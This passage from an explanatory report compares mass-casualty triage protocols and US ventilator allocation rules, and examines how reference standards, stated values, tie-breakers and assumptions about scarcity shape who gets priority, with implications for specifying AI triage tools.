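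### SALT and META change places

The choice of standard can also reverse the order of two protocols on the same measure. Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*, applied SALT and META to the records of 3,097 adults at a trauma centre in Milwaukee. META is a Spanish protocol for ambulance services that have doctors on board. The researchers compared both protocols with two main standards:

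- The Sort score gives points for consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure. A patient with the full 12 points is green, 11 is yellow, 1 to 10 is red and 0 is dead. The type of injury makes no difference.
- The Lerner criteria, from *A Consensus-based Gold Standard for the Evaluation of Mass Casualty Triage Systems* (2014), define each category by clinical findings, diagnoses and the treatment the patient turned out to need. Malik's list of eight urgent procedures comes from them.

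Specificity is the share of people outside the immediate category whom the protocol did not tag red.

| Standard | Measure | SALT | META |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort score | Sensitivity | 94.9% | 91.5% |
| Sort score | Specificity | 72.7% | 60.8% |
| Lerner criteria | Sensitivity | 68.6% | 77.1% |
| Lerner criteria | Specificity | 71.8% | 61.1% |

SALT is more sensitive than META when the Sort score defines who needs immediate care, but META is more sensitive when the Lerner criteria do. This is probably because each protocol resembles the standard on which it does better. SALT checks responsiveness, pulse and breathing, which are close to what the Sort score measures. META also has criteria for patients who may need urgent surgery, based partly on how the injury happened, and many of the Lerner criteria concern surgery and other procedures.

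A man with a stab wound to the abdomen may still be alert, with normal breathing and blood pressure. The Sort score would classify him as green, but the Lerner criteria would classify him as red if surgeons had to operate within four hours to stop internal bleeding. A protocol that includes the type of wound is more likely to classify him as red than one that checks only vital signs.

META also tagged more patients red than SALT did (about 45% versus 34%), which tends to raise sensitivity whatever the standard. Under the Lerner criteria, META correctly tagged roughly 40 more of the 460 or so immediate patients, but it also gave about 280 more unnecessary red tags. Under the Sort score, SALT did better on both measures, though its lead in sensitivity was only about 11 patients.

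The two standards disagree even more over the delayed category. SALT's sensitivity for delayed patients was 1.3% under the Sort score and 72.2% under the Lerner criteria. The Sort score classified 82% of the patients as green, whereas the Lerner criteria classified 84% as yellow. SALT tagged nobody in the sample green, so it was bound to perform very poorly under the Sort score and reasonably well under the Lerner criteria.

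Tiyawat and colleagues had to use substitutes for some judgements in both protocols because hospital records don't contain them. They also lacked the data for some of the Lerner criteria. Better records might change the exact percentages, but the Sort score and the Lerner criteria would still define urgency differently.

### A standard that experts voted on

Experts decided which events should count in the Lerner criteria, even though the criteria may seem the more objective of the two because they draw on what happened to patients in hospital. The researchers recruited 13 experts, starting with their own contacts. They interviewed six individually, until the interviews stopped producing new ideas, and turned the answers into a list of possible criteria. The panel then voted in three rounds (a modified Delphi survey). Panellists could add, remove or change criteria in the early rounds, and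 the researchers edited the wording until at least 80% agreed. All but one of the criteria passed the last round with over 90% agreement, and an e-mail vote settled the remaining one.

This was a reasonable way to get a common standard, which lets studies compare results. But panellists who agree on a text after three rounds of editing may not have agreed at the start. A panellist may accept a four-hour limit for surgery while thinking three or six hours would be better, and the published standard contains only the four-hour limit.

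The criteria also depend on what the treating doctors decided to do. In Malik and colleagues' sample, 85% of immediate patients had an airway procedure that met the criteria. The criteria will therefore classify more patients as truly immediate at a hospital that puts in breathing tubes more readily, even if its patients are no sicker.

Another panel might have produced a different list. MPTT's developers used a list from a separate international panel, and Vassallo and colleagues classed 19.5% of civilian patients in the national registry as immediate. Malik and colleagues, using the Lerner criteria, classed 11.3% as immediate. The two samples cover overlapping but different years, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the different lists.

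The Lerner criteria also don't account for scarce resources. A patient counts as expectant only if the injuries, such as burns over 90% of the body, would be fatal under any circumstances. Comparing SALT responders' decisions with these criteria therefore can't test how well they judge who will survive with the resources available, although that is the hardest decision in disaster triage.

### Newer studies

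Britain now uses newer protocols than those in the registry study. According to Malik's thesis, *Determining the optimal method of triage for the UK major incident setting*, its results led the health service to adopt the Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT), a civilian version of the BCD Sieve for adults and children. The health service has since endorsed the Ten Second Triage Tool for the first minutes of an incident. Police officers and firefighters can use it too, because they don't have to count breaths or pulse.

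Park, Vassallo and colleagues (2026), in *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, tested Ten Second Triage and MITT in a simulated attack with 37 casualties, most of them actors. Responders chose the correct category 80.3% of the time with Ten Second Triage and 79.3% with MITT. They needed about 10 seconds per casualty with Ten Second Triage and 31 with MITT.

The similar accuracy percentages mainly measure how well people followed each tool, so they do not show that the tools give the same people priority. The researchers, some of whom had helped develop Ten Second Triage, set the correct answers for each tool in advance. They based the MITT answers on the vital signs they thought each injury would cause, and the Ten Second Triage answers on the injury and how the casualty presented.

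The difference in speed is more informative. Eleven casualties needed treatment such as applying a tourniquet or opening the airway. All eleven received it within 7 minutes in every run with Ten Second Triage, but this took 23 minutes in the one run that used MITT alone. Ambulance staff did that run first, before anyone had seen the scene, so familiarity may explain part of the gap. Still, a faster tool could save more lives than a slightly more accurate one, and comparing hospital records can't reveal this.

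Stuby, Fehlmann and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Sieve versus SwissPre Prehospital Triage Algorithms*, avoided the problem that registry patients have all been treated. They used a computer model of the heart, lungs and brain to calculate when each of 30 simulated fire victims would die without help. A red tag was correct for a victim who would die within 60 minutes, and any lower category was correct for one who would live longer, so confusing yellow with green did not count as an error.

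The researchers randomly assigned health workers, mostly paramedics, to one of the two protocols. The 67 in the analysis scored an average of 17.1 out of 30 with Sieve, a simple British protocol, and 15.5 with SwissPre, a more detailed one designed for fires. When the researchers moved the limit from 60 minutes to 120, the difference shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that 60 minutes is a convention. The choice of patients also mattered, since no victim had the noisy breathing that gets a red tag under SwissPre but not under Sieve. The model still relies partly on expert judgement, because emergency experts validated it.

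### Agreement without outcomes

Some studies compare a new protocol with existing practice but have no patient outcomes to check either against. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* (Phattharapornjaroen, Khorram-Manesh and colleagues, 2026) compared that tool, a protocol meant to work across different systems, with the everyday triage of ambulance crews in three countries. After a crew had assigned a category to a patient, an observer applied the tool to the same patient, for a total of 301 patients. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 1.00 in Poland, 0.88 in Saudi Arabia and 0.78 in Thailand. The weighting counted a disagreement between red and green four times as heavily as one between red and yellow.

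These values are probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because the observers knew the crew's category before they chose their own. Suppose the Polish observer would independently have disagreed with the crew on 10 of the 100 patients, all borderline cases. With Poland's mix of about one third red and two thirds yellow, kappa would be about 0.78. If knowing the crew's category led the observer to agree in all ten cases, kappa would rise to 1.00 even though the protocols were the same.

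The Polish sample also had no green patients, so it barely tested the line between yellow and green, where trained raters using SALT had disagreed most in the study by Fisher and colleagues. In the other two countries, crews used five-level scales, and the researchers merged the lowest three levels into green, which hid any disagreement among them.

The remaining disagreements are more informative than the kappas. In Saudi Arabia, the tool moved seven patients from red to yellow, including one with a dangerous complication of diabetes and one with internal bleeding. Phattharapornjaroen and colleagues consider this unsafe in daily practice but suggest it might be correct in a disaster, because such patients may be able to wait longer than someone with severe injuries. If so, whether the yellow tag is under-triage depends on the setting. The study has no data on whether these patients could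 have waited.

### What outcomes can and cannot settle

Once someone has chosen an outcome to judge protocols by, evidence can rule some of them out. For example, MSTART clearly beat RAMP on urgent procedures in Malik and colleagues' data. Evidence can also show which signs deserve attention, such as fast breathing. With enough good records, researchers should be able to resolve many such disputes.

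Choosing between protocols is harder when they make different kinds of error. Malik and colleagues recommended the BCD Sieve, although MSTART had a higher AUC on both outcomes. Among 1,000 adults under 65, the published rates imply that the BCD Sieve would find about 22 more of the people who need an urgent procedure than MSTART would, but would also give about 195 more people an unnecessary red tag. Choosing it makes sense only if missing one person who needs an urgent procedure is at least nine times as bad as giving one unnecessary red tag. The researchers put sensitivity first mainly because delay harms critically injured people, but they did not state a ratio.

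For a simple choice between red and not red, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a point of each counts equally. In the military data that Suda and colleagues cite, MPTT had a sensitivity of 69.9% and a specificity of 65.3%, while START had 38.7% and 96.9%. Their AUCs are nearly equal, at about 68%, but START missed about twice as many of the people who needed a life-saving procedure.

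The right balance depends partly on resources. PRIOR, a German protocol, over-triages on purpose. In simulations judged against a panel of physicians, it had a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.75, compared with 0.98 and 0.92 for a modified START. *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm* points out that a well-equipped region may be able to cope with the extra red tags, while one short of staff may not. How much over-triage to accept is partly a factual question. Malik and colleagues cite a study of 220 bombings in which deaths among critically injured survivors rose in line with over-triage. If the only goal were to save as many lives as possible, planners could eventually answer the question with better data of this sort.

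But triage also serves goals other than saving lives. For example, a stable man with a crushed leg and no pulse below the injury will live whether or not he gets priority, but he will lose the leg unless surgeons operate soon. If they operate within four hours, he counts as immediate under the Lerner criteria, as 606 patients did in Malik and colleagues' sample. A red tag for him would be an error under the 60-minute rule in the Swiss simulation and over-triage under a standard based on death. Ventilator rules raise similar conflicts over which benefits should count.

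An AI developer also has to decide the man's priority, perhaps without noticing. *Triage in major incidents* describes the use of machine learning to build triage tools, and calls it vital that these tools find patients who need time-critical, life-saving procedures. A model trained on labels that follow the Lerner criteria would treat his leg as a reason for a red tag, while one trained on records of deaths would give him a lower priority. More patient records would make each model better at predicting its own label, but the two would still assign him different priorities.

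## What happens when ventilator allocation rules rest on different values?

Ventilator rules that rest on different values mostly give the lowest priority to different patients. When researchers applied two prominent American rules to the same records, only 14% of the patients who ranked last under either rule ranked last under both. The effect on overall results is less predictable. In one simulation, the rules that saved the most lives also tended to save the most years of life, although ethicists often treat these as competing aims.

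A ventilator breathes for patients who can't breathe well enough alone, and most people who need one will die without it. In a severe shortage, hospitals would allocate ventilators under crisis standards of care, the official rules for when a hospital or region can't treat everyone to the usual standard. American hospitals largely avoided rationing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, so researchers have tested the rules mainly on the records of patients who all received one.

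Most of the rules start from the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and measures how badly six organ systems are failing. Ventilator rules mostly give sicker patients lower priority, because a patient with several failing organs may well die even on a ventilator, whereas field protocols usually give people higher priority as their condition gets worse.

### Values named in the rules

Ventilator rules tend to state their aims more openly than field protocols do. The main aims are:

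- Saving the most lives. New York's rule of 2015 counts survival of the present illness and ignores how long the patient may live afterwards.
- Saving the most years of life. The rule that White and Lo proposed in 2020 balances the short-term and long-term risks of death, so chronic illness lowers a patient's priority.
- Giving priority to the young, either because they have more years to gain or because they have not yet had the stages of life that older people have had.
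- Giving priority to health workers, who may recover and treat others. The University of California's rule exempts critical care workers from triage for three days and then gives them extra priority.
- Giving everyone an equal chance, usually by lottery.

Most rules combine several aims. A typical one ranks patients by SOFA score, lowers the priority of those with serious chronic illness, and breaks ties by age, then by lottery. Some also favour pregnant patients, and a version from the University of Pittsburgh favours people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. These descriptions draw on Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020), *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, and Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Simulating crisis triage*.

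Ventilator allocation rules can reflect the public's values as well as doctors'. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) reports that New York published draft rules in 2007 and revised them in 2015, partly to reflect the public's values.

### Variation across US states

In *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) found that only 26 states had public guidelines for allocating ventilators among adults in May 2020. The guidelines differed at almost every step.

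| Feature | Number of the 26 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Use the standard SOFA score | 15 |
| Exclude some patients outright | 11 |
| Advise against excluding whole categories of patient | 3 |
| Give pregnant patients priority from the start | 4 |
| Give health workers or other key workers priority from the start | 3 |
| Use age as a first tie-breaker | 6 |
| Use order of arrival as a first tie-breaker | 5 |
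| Discuss taking a ventilator from one patient for another | 22 |

The exclusions can matter more than the scores. Some states excluded people with end-stage organ disease, severe dementia or cancer that had spread. A patient on dialysis may have years to live and a good chance of surviving pneumonia, but a state that excludes dialysis patients would not consider that chance.

Piscitello and colleagues also describe a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and a chronic condition likely to cause death within a year. This patient would have intermediate priority in Pennsylvania and high priority in New York. The two states could agree completely about the patient's prospects and still assign different priorities, because New York's rule gives no weight to what happens after the patient leaves hospital.

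Other differences look more like administrative defaults than considered values. Allocating ventilators by order of arrival is easy, but it favours people who live near a hospital and seek care early. No guideline reported a check of whether it achieved its aims. A developer who told an AI to follow "American ventilator guidelines" would leave most of the contested choices open.

### Rules that changed after legal objections

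Disabled people's advocates objected that some of these rules broke federal anti-discrimination law, and the civil rights office of the US health department (HHS) took up their complaints. Several states then changed their rules:

- Alabama had 2010 guidelines that allegedly discriminated by intellectual disability and set strict age limits. The version that replaced them includes only clinical considerations, according to *No protocol and no liability*, a survey of state rules.
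- Pennsylvania had listed specific impairments that lowered a patient's priority. It revised the rule in April 2020, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Pennsylvania Reverses Guidance on Disability Care During Covid-19* (2020).
- Tennessee faced a complaint that its plan would deny ventilators to people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, brain injury or dementia. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *OCR resolves complaint with Tennessee following revision to crisis standards of care* (2020) describes the objection and the settlement that June.
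- Utah revised its rule on both age and disability in August 2020. This was the office's seventh such settlement of the pandemic, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020).

White and Lo's rule also changed in April 2020 because of concerns about discrimination. Walsh and colleagues report that federal guidance in 2022 led several more states to revise their rules. The survey by Piscitello and colleagues therefore describes some rules that no longer exist. An AI that learned from the guidelines of early 2020 could apply criteria that states have since withdrawn.

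The objections applied even if the old rules predicted survival well. Someone with an advanced neuromuscular disease may be less likely to survive, but the law limits how far a state can rely on the diagnosis. Walsh and colleagues think rules are most open to challenge when they aren't based on an individual prediction of survival to hospital discharge. If they are right, the law makes it easier to try to save the most lives than the most years of life.

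A rule without a list of diagnoses is also harder to apply consistently. Wunsch and colleagues tested the original version of White and Lo's rule because they could not easily turn the revised one into criteria for individual patients. They note that Colorado, which based its guidelines on the rule, went back to naming specific diagnoses.

### New York's rule and White and Lo's rule on 40,439 admissions

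Wunsch and colleagues applied both rules to 40,439 intensive care admissions of patients who received ventilators at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. New York's rule put about 9% of admissions in the lowest priority category, and White and Lo's put about 4% there. Only 1.6% were in the lowest category under both rules.

| | White and Lo: lowest | White and Lo: higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
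| New York: lowest | 1.6% | 7.4% | 9% |
| New York: higher | 2.4% | 88.6% | 91% |
| Total | 4% | 96% | 100% |

The rules agree on the 1.6% of patients whom both put last and the 88.6% whom neither puts last, so observed agreement is about 0.902. By chance, they would agree on 0.09 × 0.04 + 0.91 × 0.96, or about 0.877. Kappa is then (0.902 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877), or about 0.20, which matches the published figure.

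Raw agreement is as high as 90% because most patients were never candidates for refusal. A rule that put nobody last would agree with New York's on 91% of patients, slightly more than White and Lo's does, and its kappa would be 0. Raw agreement is a poor way to score an AI that allocates ventilators, because the AI could get 91% without identifying a single patient whom New York would refuse.

Most of the mismatch comes from the two scoring systems. New York puts patients last if their SOFA score is 12 or more, or if they have one of a short list of conditions that usually kill quickly even with treatment. White and Lo's rule gives 1 to 4 points for the SOFA score, plus 2 for a major chronic illness or 4 for a severe one, and puts patients last if they have at least 6 points. Organ failure alone adds at most 4 points, so nobody comes last under their rule without a chronic illness.

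New York's rule gave the lowest priority to 1,434 patients who had the highest priority under White and Lo's. All of these patients must have had a condition on New York's list, because the points for a SOFA score of 12 would have kept them out of White and Lo's highest category. The most common condition by far was a cardiac arrest that nobody had witnessed or that did not respond to treatment. This part of the disagreement may not be about values, since both rules are meant to favor patients who are likely to survive in the short term, but only New York's uses cardiac arrest to predict survival.

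New York's rule gave the highest priority to 580 patients whom White and Lo's rule put last. By the same reasoning, they all had a severe chronic illness and a SOFA score of 6 or 7. Here the values do conflict, because these patients had fairly good chances of surviving the present illness but perhaps not many years to live. A gap in New York's rule may also explain some of these cases. The published rule had no category for a score of exactly 7, and the researchers gave those patients the highest priority.

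Of the patients New York's rule put last, 39% survived to leave hospital, compared with 56% of those White and Lo's rule put last. New York's rule was therefore better at identifying patients likely to die in hospital, which is its purpose. White and Lo's rule is also meant to predict later deaths, but the study did not follow patients after discharge, so the comparison is less fair to that rule. Either rule could have denied a ventilator to many people who would have lived.

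The timing of the measurements also affected who came last. When the researchers used each patient's worst readings from the first 24 hours instead of the first readings, 60% of SOFA scores changed, and the share of patients New York's rule put last rose from 8.9% to 11.3%. Two hospitals with New York's values and rule could refuse ventilators to different patients because they took blood samples at different times.

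### Lives and life-years in a simulated shortage

Two rules could refuse different people and still save the same number. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) tested this on records of 3,707 admissions to one hospital system around Rochester, New York, in 2020 and 2021. All the patients had received ventilators, so the researchers knew who had survived with one. They simulated shortages, applied five protocols and a lottery, and assumed that anyone refused a ventilator would die.

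The table shows how many more lives and years of life each protocol saved than random allocation when there was one ventilator for every two patients. Figures are per 1,000 patients overall, except in the last three columns, where they are per 1,000 patients in that column's group.

| Protocol | Lives | Life-years | Lives, Black patients | Lives, Hispanic patients | Lives, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
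| Age, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| SOFA score, ungrouped | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Colorado's protocol combines SOFA bands with an index of chronic illness that includes age. Maryland's combines SOFA bands with a penalty for illness likely to cause death within a year.

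The protocols that saved more lives also saved more life-years, except that Maryland's saved slightly more life-years than New York's but fewer lives. A planner who wanted to save the most lives and one who wanted to save the most life-years would both have chosen ranking by age from among these protocols, even though their values conflict in principle.

Whether saving the most lives also saves the most years of life depends on who gets ill. In Rochester, survival fell from 93% among patients under 25 to 50% among those over 85, so the patients most likely to survive also had the most years ahead of them. In an epidemic that was deadliest for young adults, the two aims could require choosing different patients.

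The protocols' stated values also predicted their results poorly. New York's rule aims to save the most lives, yet it saved fewer than half as many as the age protocol. It also saved fewer than ranking patients by ungrouped SOFA score, which uses the same information for the same purpose. Herington and colleagues suggest that New York's three SOFA bands are too broad. About 86% of patients had scores of 7 or less, which put them in the highest-priority band, where a lottery decided among them.

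Age was a strong predictor of survival in these records, so an AI told only to save the most lives might learn to favour the young. New York's rule does not use age to rank adults, and Herington and colleagues call the legal status of age-based protocols uncertain. Planners who want to save the most lives without ranking people by age have to state both requirements.

### When scarcity makes the choice of rule matter

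The differences between protocols were largest when there was about one ventilator for every two patients. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age protocol saved only about 5 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery, and about 3 more than New York's rule. Some pattern like this is inevitable, because the order of priority makes no difference if everyone gets a ventilator or nobody does.

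But the simulation's design understates how much a rule can do in a mild shortage. It pairs patients at random and lets the protocol choose only within each pair. With nine ventilators for ten patients, four out of five pairs get two ventilators, so the protocol chooses between patients only in the remaining fifth. This restriction alone would cut the age protocol's gain from 29 lives to about 6.

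A real triage committee would be more likely to rank everyone together. Based on the survival rates that Herington and colleagues report for each age group and SOFA band, if the committee had 900 ventilators for 1,000 patients, refusing the oldest 100 would save about 18 more lives than a lottery, and New York's rule would save about 20 more. With only 500 ventilators, the age protocol would save about 42 more lives than a lottery, and New York's rule about 15 more. On these rough figures, the choice between the two rules hardly affects how many lives are saved in a mild shortage, but it matters a great deal in a moderate one.

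Even when the rules save nearly the same number of lives, they exclude different people. New York's would exclude the patients with the worst organ failure, while the age protocol would exclude the oldest. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved could be indifferent between them, but an 88-year-old with a SOFA score of 3 would have a better chance of getting a ventilator under New York's rule.

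*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that scarcity should also affect which value a planner puts first. In its model, the worst-off patients gain less from a ventilator than others do. An efficient policy treats those who gain most, while a fair policy treats the worst-off first. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are in the worst-off group and there are 20 ventilators. At least 20 of the 40 will go without under either policy, so the fair policy can't improve the position of whoever ends up worst off, and the planner might as well choose the efficient one. With enough ventilators for all 40, the fair policy does improve that position, and the case for it becomes stronger.

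The argument works if fairness means improving the position of whoever ends up worst off. With 20 ventilators, a planner who values treating each worst-off patient would still face a conflict between fairness and efficiency, because the fair policy would help 20 such patients and the efficient policy would help none.

### Racial disparities

The Rochester simulation also tested whether saving more lives conflicts with treating racial groups equally. Under the age protocol, 65% of Hispanic patients, 60% of Black patients and 47% of White patients received ventilators. The differences arose largely because the White patients were older on average. Under New York's rule, about half of each group received ventilators.

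Herington and colleagues describe choosing New York's rule for the sake of equality as "levelling down", which means making some groups worse off without much benefit to anyone else. That description does not quite fit when the alternative is the age protocol, because White patients, who made up three quarters of the sample, would lose about 9 more lives per 1,000 under that protocol than under New York's rule. Among 1,000 patients of all groups, the age protocol would save about 13 more Black and 5 more Hispanic patients but about 7 fewer White patients, so the groups' interests conflict even though the total rises.

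Maryland's protocol is a clearer example of levelling down. It produced smaller disparities than the ungrouped SOFA score but saved fewer lives in all three groups. Anyone who cares about how each group fares, and not just about the gaps between groups, has reason to prefer the ungrouped score.

The direction of these disparities may be specific to Rochester, where the researchers suspect that the two major hospital systems serve different populations. In Wunsch and colleagues' national sample, both rules put a slightly larger proportion of non-White patients last. An AI developer can't assume that a rule that favours one group at one hospital will favour the same group at another.

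### How ties can replace the stated value

Rules with broad categories often leave patients tied, and the choice then depends on the tie-breaker. *Empirical Assessment of COVID-19 Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) compared every pair among 27 COVID-19 patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital.

| State rule | Pairs tied on priority |
|---|---|
| New York | 100% |
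| Maryland | 93% |
| Pennsylvania | 86% |
| Colorado | 32% |

New York's rule put all 27 patients in the same category, so a lottery decided among them. COVID-19 often damages mainly the lungs, so patients can be dangerously ill and still have low SOFA scores. Maryland and Pennsylvania broke ties by age before turning to a lottery. Both rules present age as a secondary consideration, but it decided most pairs of these patients, roughly 60% under Maryland's rule and 70% under Pennsylvania's.

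The sample was very small, but a larger study found the same problem. Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines*, used records of 2,272 COVID-19 patients from hospitals across the United States. They repeatedly drew five patients at random and checked which one each rule would select. Under New York's rule, patients tied for first place in 94% of the draws.

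The study also shows that a triage rule may choose survivors less often when a state removes age as a tie-breaker, as many have done on federal advice. In groups that included both survivors and non-survivors, New York's rule chose a survivor 61% of the time when a lottery broke ties and 71% of the time when age did. Using age instead of a lottery improved Colorado's rule by only a percentage point or two, since it had fewer ties and already took chronic illness into account.

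None of the rules predicted death well. The AUC was 0.61 for New York's and 0.67 for Colorado's, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using a lottery instead therefore means giving up only a weak prediction of who will die. People who favour equal chances could reasonably ask for a more accurate score before they abandon the lottery.

### Nine invented patients

A small exercise makes the differences easier to see. Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the Lottery*, invented nine patients who needed ventilators, assumed that three ventilators were free and applied six protocols from 2020. Every protocol that reached a decision gave a ventilator to a 28-year-old firefighter with a SOFA score of 5 and no chronic illness. The other two went to different people:

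| Protocol | Other patients who received a ventilator |
|---|---|
| New York | A man of 92 with dementia; a man of 57 with late-stage multiple sclerosis |
| Pennsylvania (Pittsburgh) | The man of 92; a man of 50 with controlled high blood pressure |
| Florida (Baptist Health) | The man of 92; the man of 50 |
| Maryland | A pregnant woman of 27; a patient of 40 with metastatic breast cancer |
| California | The pregnant woman; a nurse of 45 with a SOFA score of 14 |
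| Nebraska | No decision: five patients qualified, with no rule for choosing among them |

California's protocol gave so much weight to occupation that the nurse received a ventilator despite having the worst organ failure of the nine patients. No other protocol gave her one. The man with multiple sclerosis had the lowest SOFA score, 2, but the Florida protocol excluded him because of his illness.

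Sohmer and colleagues conclude that no two protocols chose the same patients, but their results show that Pennsylvania's and Florida's did. New York's might have matched them with a different tie-breaker. Four patients tied for the three ventilators under New York's protocol, and the study broke the tie by order of arrival, although Piscitello and colleagues list New York's tie-breaker as a lottery. A lottery would have had a one in four chance of refusing the man with multiple sclerosis, which would have left the same three patients that Pennsylvania and Florida chose.

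Maryland's result looks like a mistake. Its rule penalises metastatic cancer, so the man of 50, who had a lower SOFA score and no such penalty, should have ranked above the patient with cancer. Nine invented patients are not enough to measure how often protocols disagree, but they show that a difference in outcome may come from a value, a tie or an error in applying the rule. Readers can't tell which from the list of winners alone.

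### Rules that take ventilators back

Most of these comparisons cover only the first decision, but most ventilator rules also require reassessment. New York's rule calls for it after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who has not improved enough can lose the ventilator to someone else. Wunsch and colleagues found that reassessment could matter more than the initial ranking. Of the patients still in intensive care at 120 hours who had not already fallen into New York's lowest category, 28% would have moved into it then.

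Reassessment also requires a value judgment about how long each patient should have to recover. A shorter trial frees ventilators sooner but risks giving up on people who improve slowly. The state rules differ on this too. Colorado's, for example, allowed withdrawal only after 14 to 21 days, according to Piscitello and colleagues.

Walsh and colleagues built a simulation that includes these later decisions, using the records of 2,365 patients who were on ventilators in a New York City hospital system in spring 2020. Rationing begins when 250 ventilators are in use, 95% of the system's pre-pandemic supply. Each simulated morning, the program assigns the available ventilators, reassesses patients whose review is due and withdraws ventilators where the rule requires it. The researchers ran it 10,000 times for each of eight strategies, including a lottery, first come first served, and rules from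 New York, Maryland, Pittsburgh, California and Saskatchewan.

The researchers have published the method but not the results, so we don't yet know which strategy would save the most lives once reassessment is taken into account. The design should be a fairer test than random pairs, because patients compete with whoever else needs a ventilator that day. The researchers still assume that patients who lose a ventilator die, although they also ran versions in which 10% or 30% of those who actually survived would live without one.

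The simulation can only test rules that a computer can apply to hospital records. In 2021 the Pittsburgh guidelines replaced SOFA scores and lists of chronic illnesses with estimates of each patient's risk of death. Walsh and colleagues could not reconstruct those estimates from the records, so they kept the older scoring. Their results for Pittsburgh will therefore describe the guidelines as they stood before the 2021 change.

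## How much of the disagreement is about facts, values or error?

No study has fully divided triage disagreement into facts, values and error. The best available figures suggest that nearly half of the disagreement between doctors about a patient's chance of survival is inconsistency that also appears when the same doctor judges the same case twice. Researchers have shown that values and assumptions about scarcity can change triage decisions, but not how much everyday disagreement they cause.

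When two people give the same casualty different priorities, there are four possible sources. Each calls for a different remedy in an AI's specification.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A responder miscounts a pulse or forgets a step of the protocol | Correct the label, or let software apply the rule |
| Prediction | One doctor puts the chance of survival at 60%, another at 30% | Train the AI on patient outcomes and check its probabilities against them |
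| Weights on outcomes | One medic accepts many unnecessary red tags to avoid one missed emergency, another accepts few | Have someone with the authority to do so choose the trade-off and state it |
| Scarcity | One responder imagines four ambulances, another sixteen | Tell the AI what is available, or what to assume |

Outcomes can settle a dispute about predictions only if someone can observe them. The review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* points out that many medical predictions involve outcomes no one can observe. For example, a doctor may predict that one treatment will work better than another, but if the patient never receives the second treatment, no one can see how it would have worked. Triage depends on predictions of this kind.

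### From a cost ratio to a decision threshold

Suppose a medic has to decide whether to give a casualty priority. Let p be the probability that the casualty is an emergency, and let R be how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to escalate unnecessarily.

- If the medic gives priority, the decision is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p.
- If the medic withholds priority, the decision is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pR.

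Giving priority is better when pR is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above the decision threshold of 1/(1 + R). *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to analyse how AI systems triage patients.

Suppose medics A and B examine a man after a crash and agree there is a 15% chance he needs urgent care. They disagree about how much worse it is to miss an urgent case than to treat a non-urgent one as urgent.

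| | Medic A | Medic B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio R | 10 | 3 |
| Threshold, 1/(1 + R) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Expected cost of withholding priority | 0.15 × 10 = 1.50 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Expected cost of giving priority | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Decision | Gives priority | Withholds priority |

A and B act differently although they agree completely about the man's condition. A better diagnostic test might move the probability above or below both thresholds, but it would not change the trade-off either makes.

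### Choices alone do not reveal values

The same two decisions could come from a disagreement about facts. Suppose that B also considers missing an urgent case 10 times as bad as giving priority unnecessarily, and so has a threshold of 0.09, but thinks the man has only a 5% chance of needing urgent care. B again withholds priority. Someone who saw only the two tags could not tell whether the medics disagreed about the man's condition or about how bad each mistake would be.

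Watching them triage more patients might not help. A medic gives priority whenever the odds of an emergency, p/(1 − p), multiplied by R exceed 1. Suppose B has a cost ratio of 10 but always puts the odds at three tenths of A's figure. For the man in the crash, A's odds are 0.176, so B's are 0.053, a probability of about 5%. Multiplying the odds by 0.3 has the same effect on every decision as reducing R from 10 to 3. Even a thousand of B's choices would therefore look the same as those of someone who shared A's probabilities and had a cost ratio of 3.

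B's tags are the same whether B underestimates risk or sincerely gives less weight to missed emergencies. The difference matters when an AI learns from those tags. The developer should correct an underestimate of risk, but may have reason to preserve B's judgement about how much missed emergencies matter, or at least to ask whether B's employer shares it.

The solution is to ask for probabilities as well as decisions. Yamin and colleagues did this with language models, asking for the probability in a separate query that did not mention costs or actions. Probabilities and decisions are harder to separate with people, because a doctor who has already decided to send for an ambulance may state a higher probability to justify the decision.

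### How scarcity affects the cost ratio

Even a correctly measured cost ratio reflects beliefs about facts as well as values. Suppose every missed emergency lowers the patient's chance of survival by the same amount, and an unnecessary red tag does harm only when it causes another emergency patient to be missed. If the chance of this is 1 in 10, an unnecessary tag is a tenth as bad as a missed emergency, so R is 10. If the chance is 1 in 3, R is 3. Medics A and B could therefore have different cost ratios even if both want only to save as many lives as possible, because A expects plenty of ambulances and B does not.

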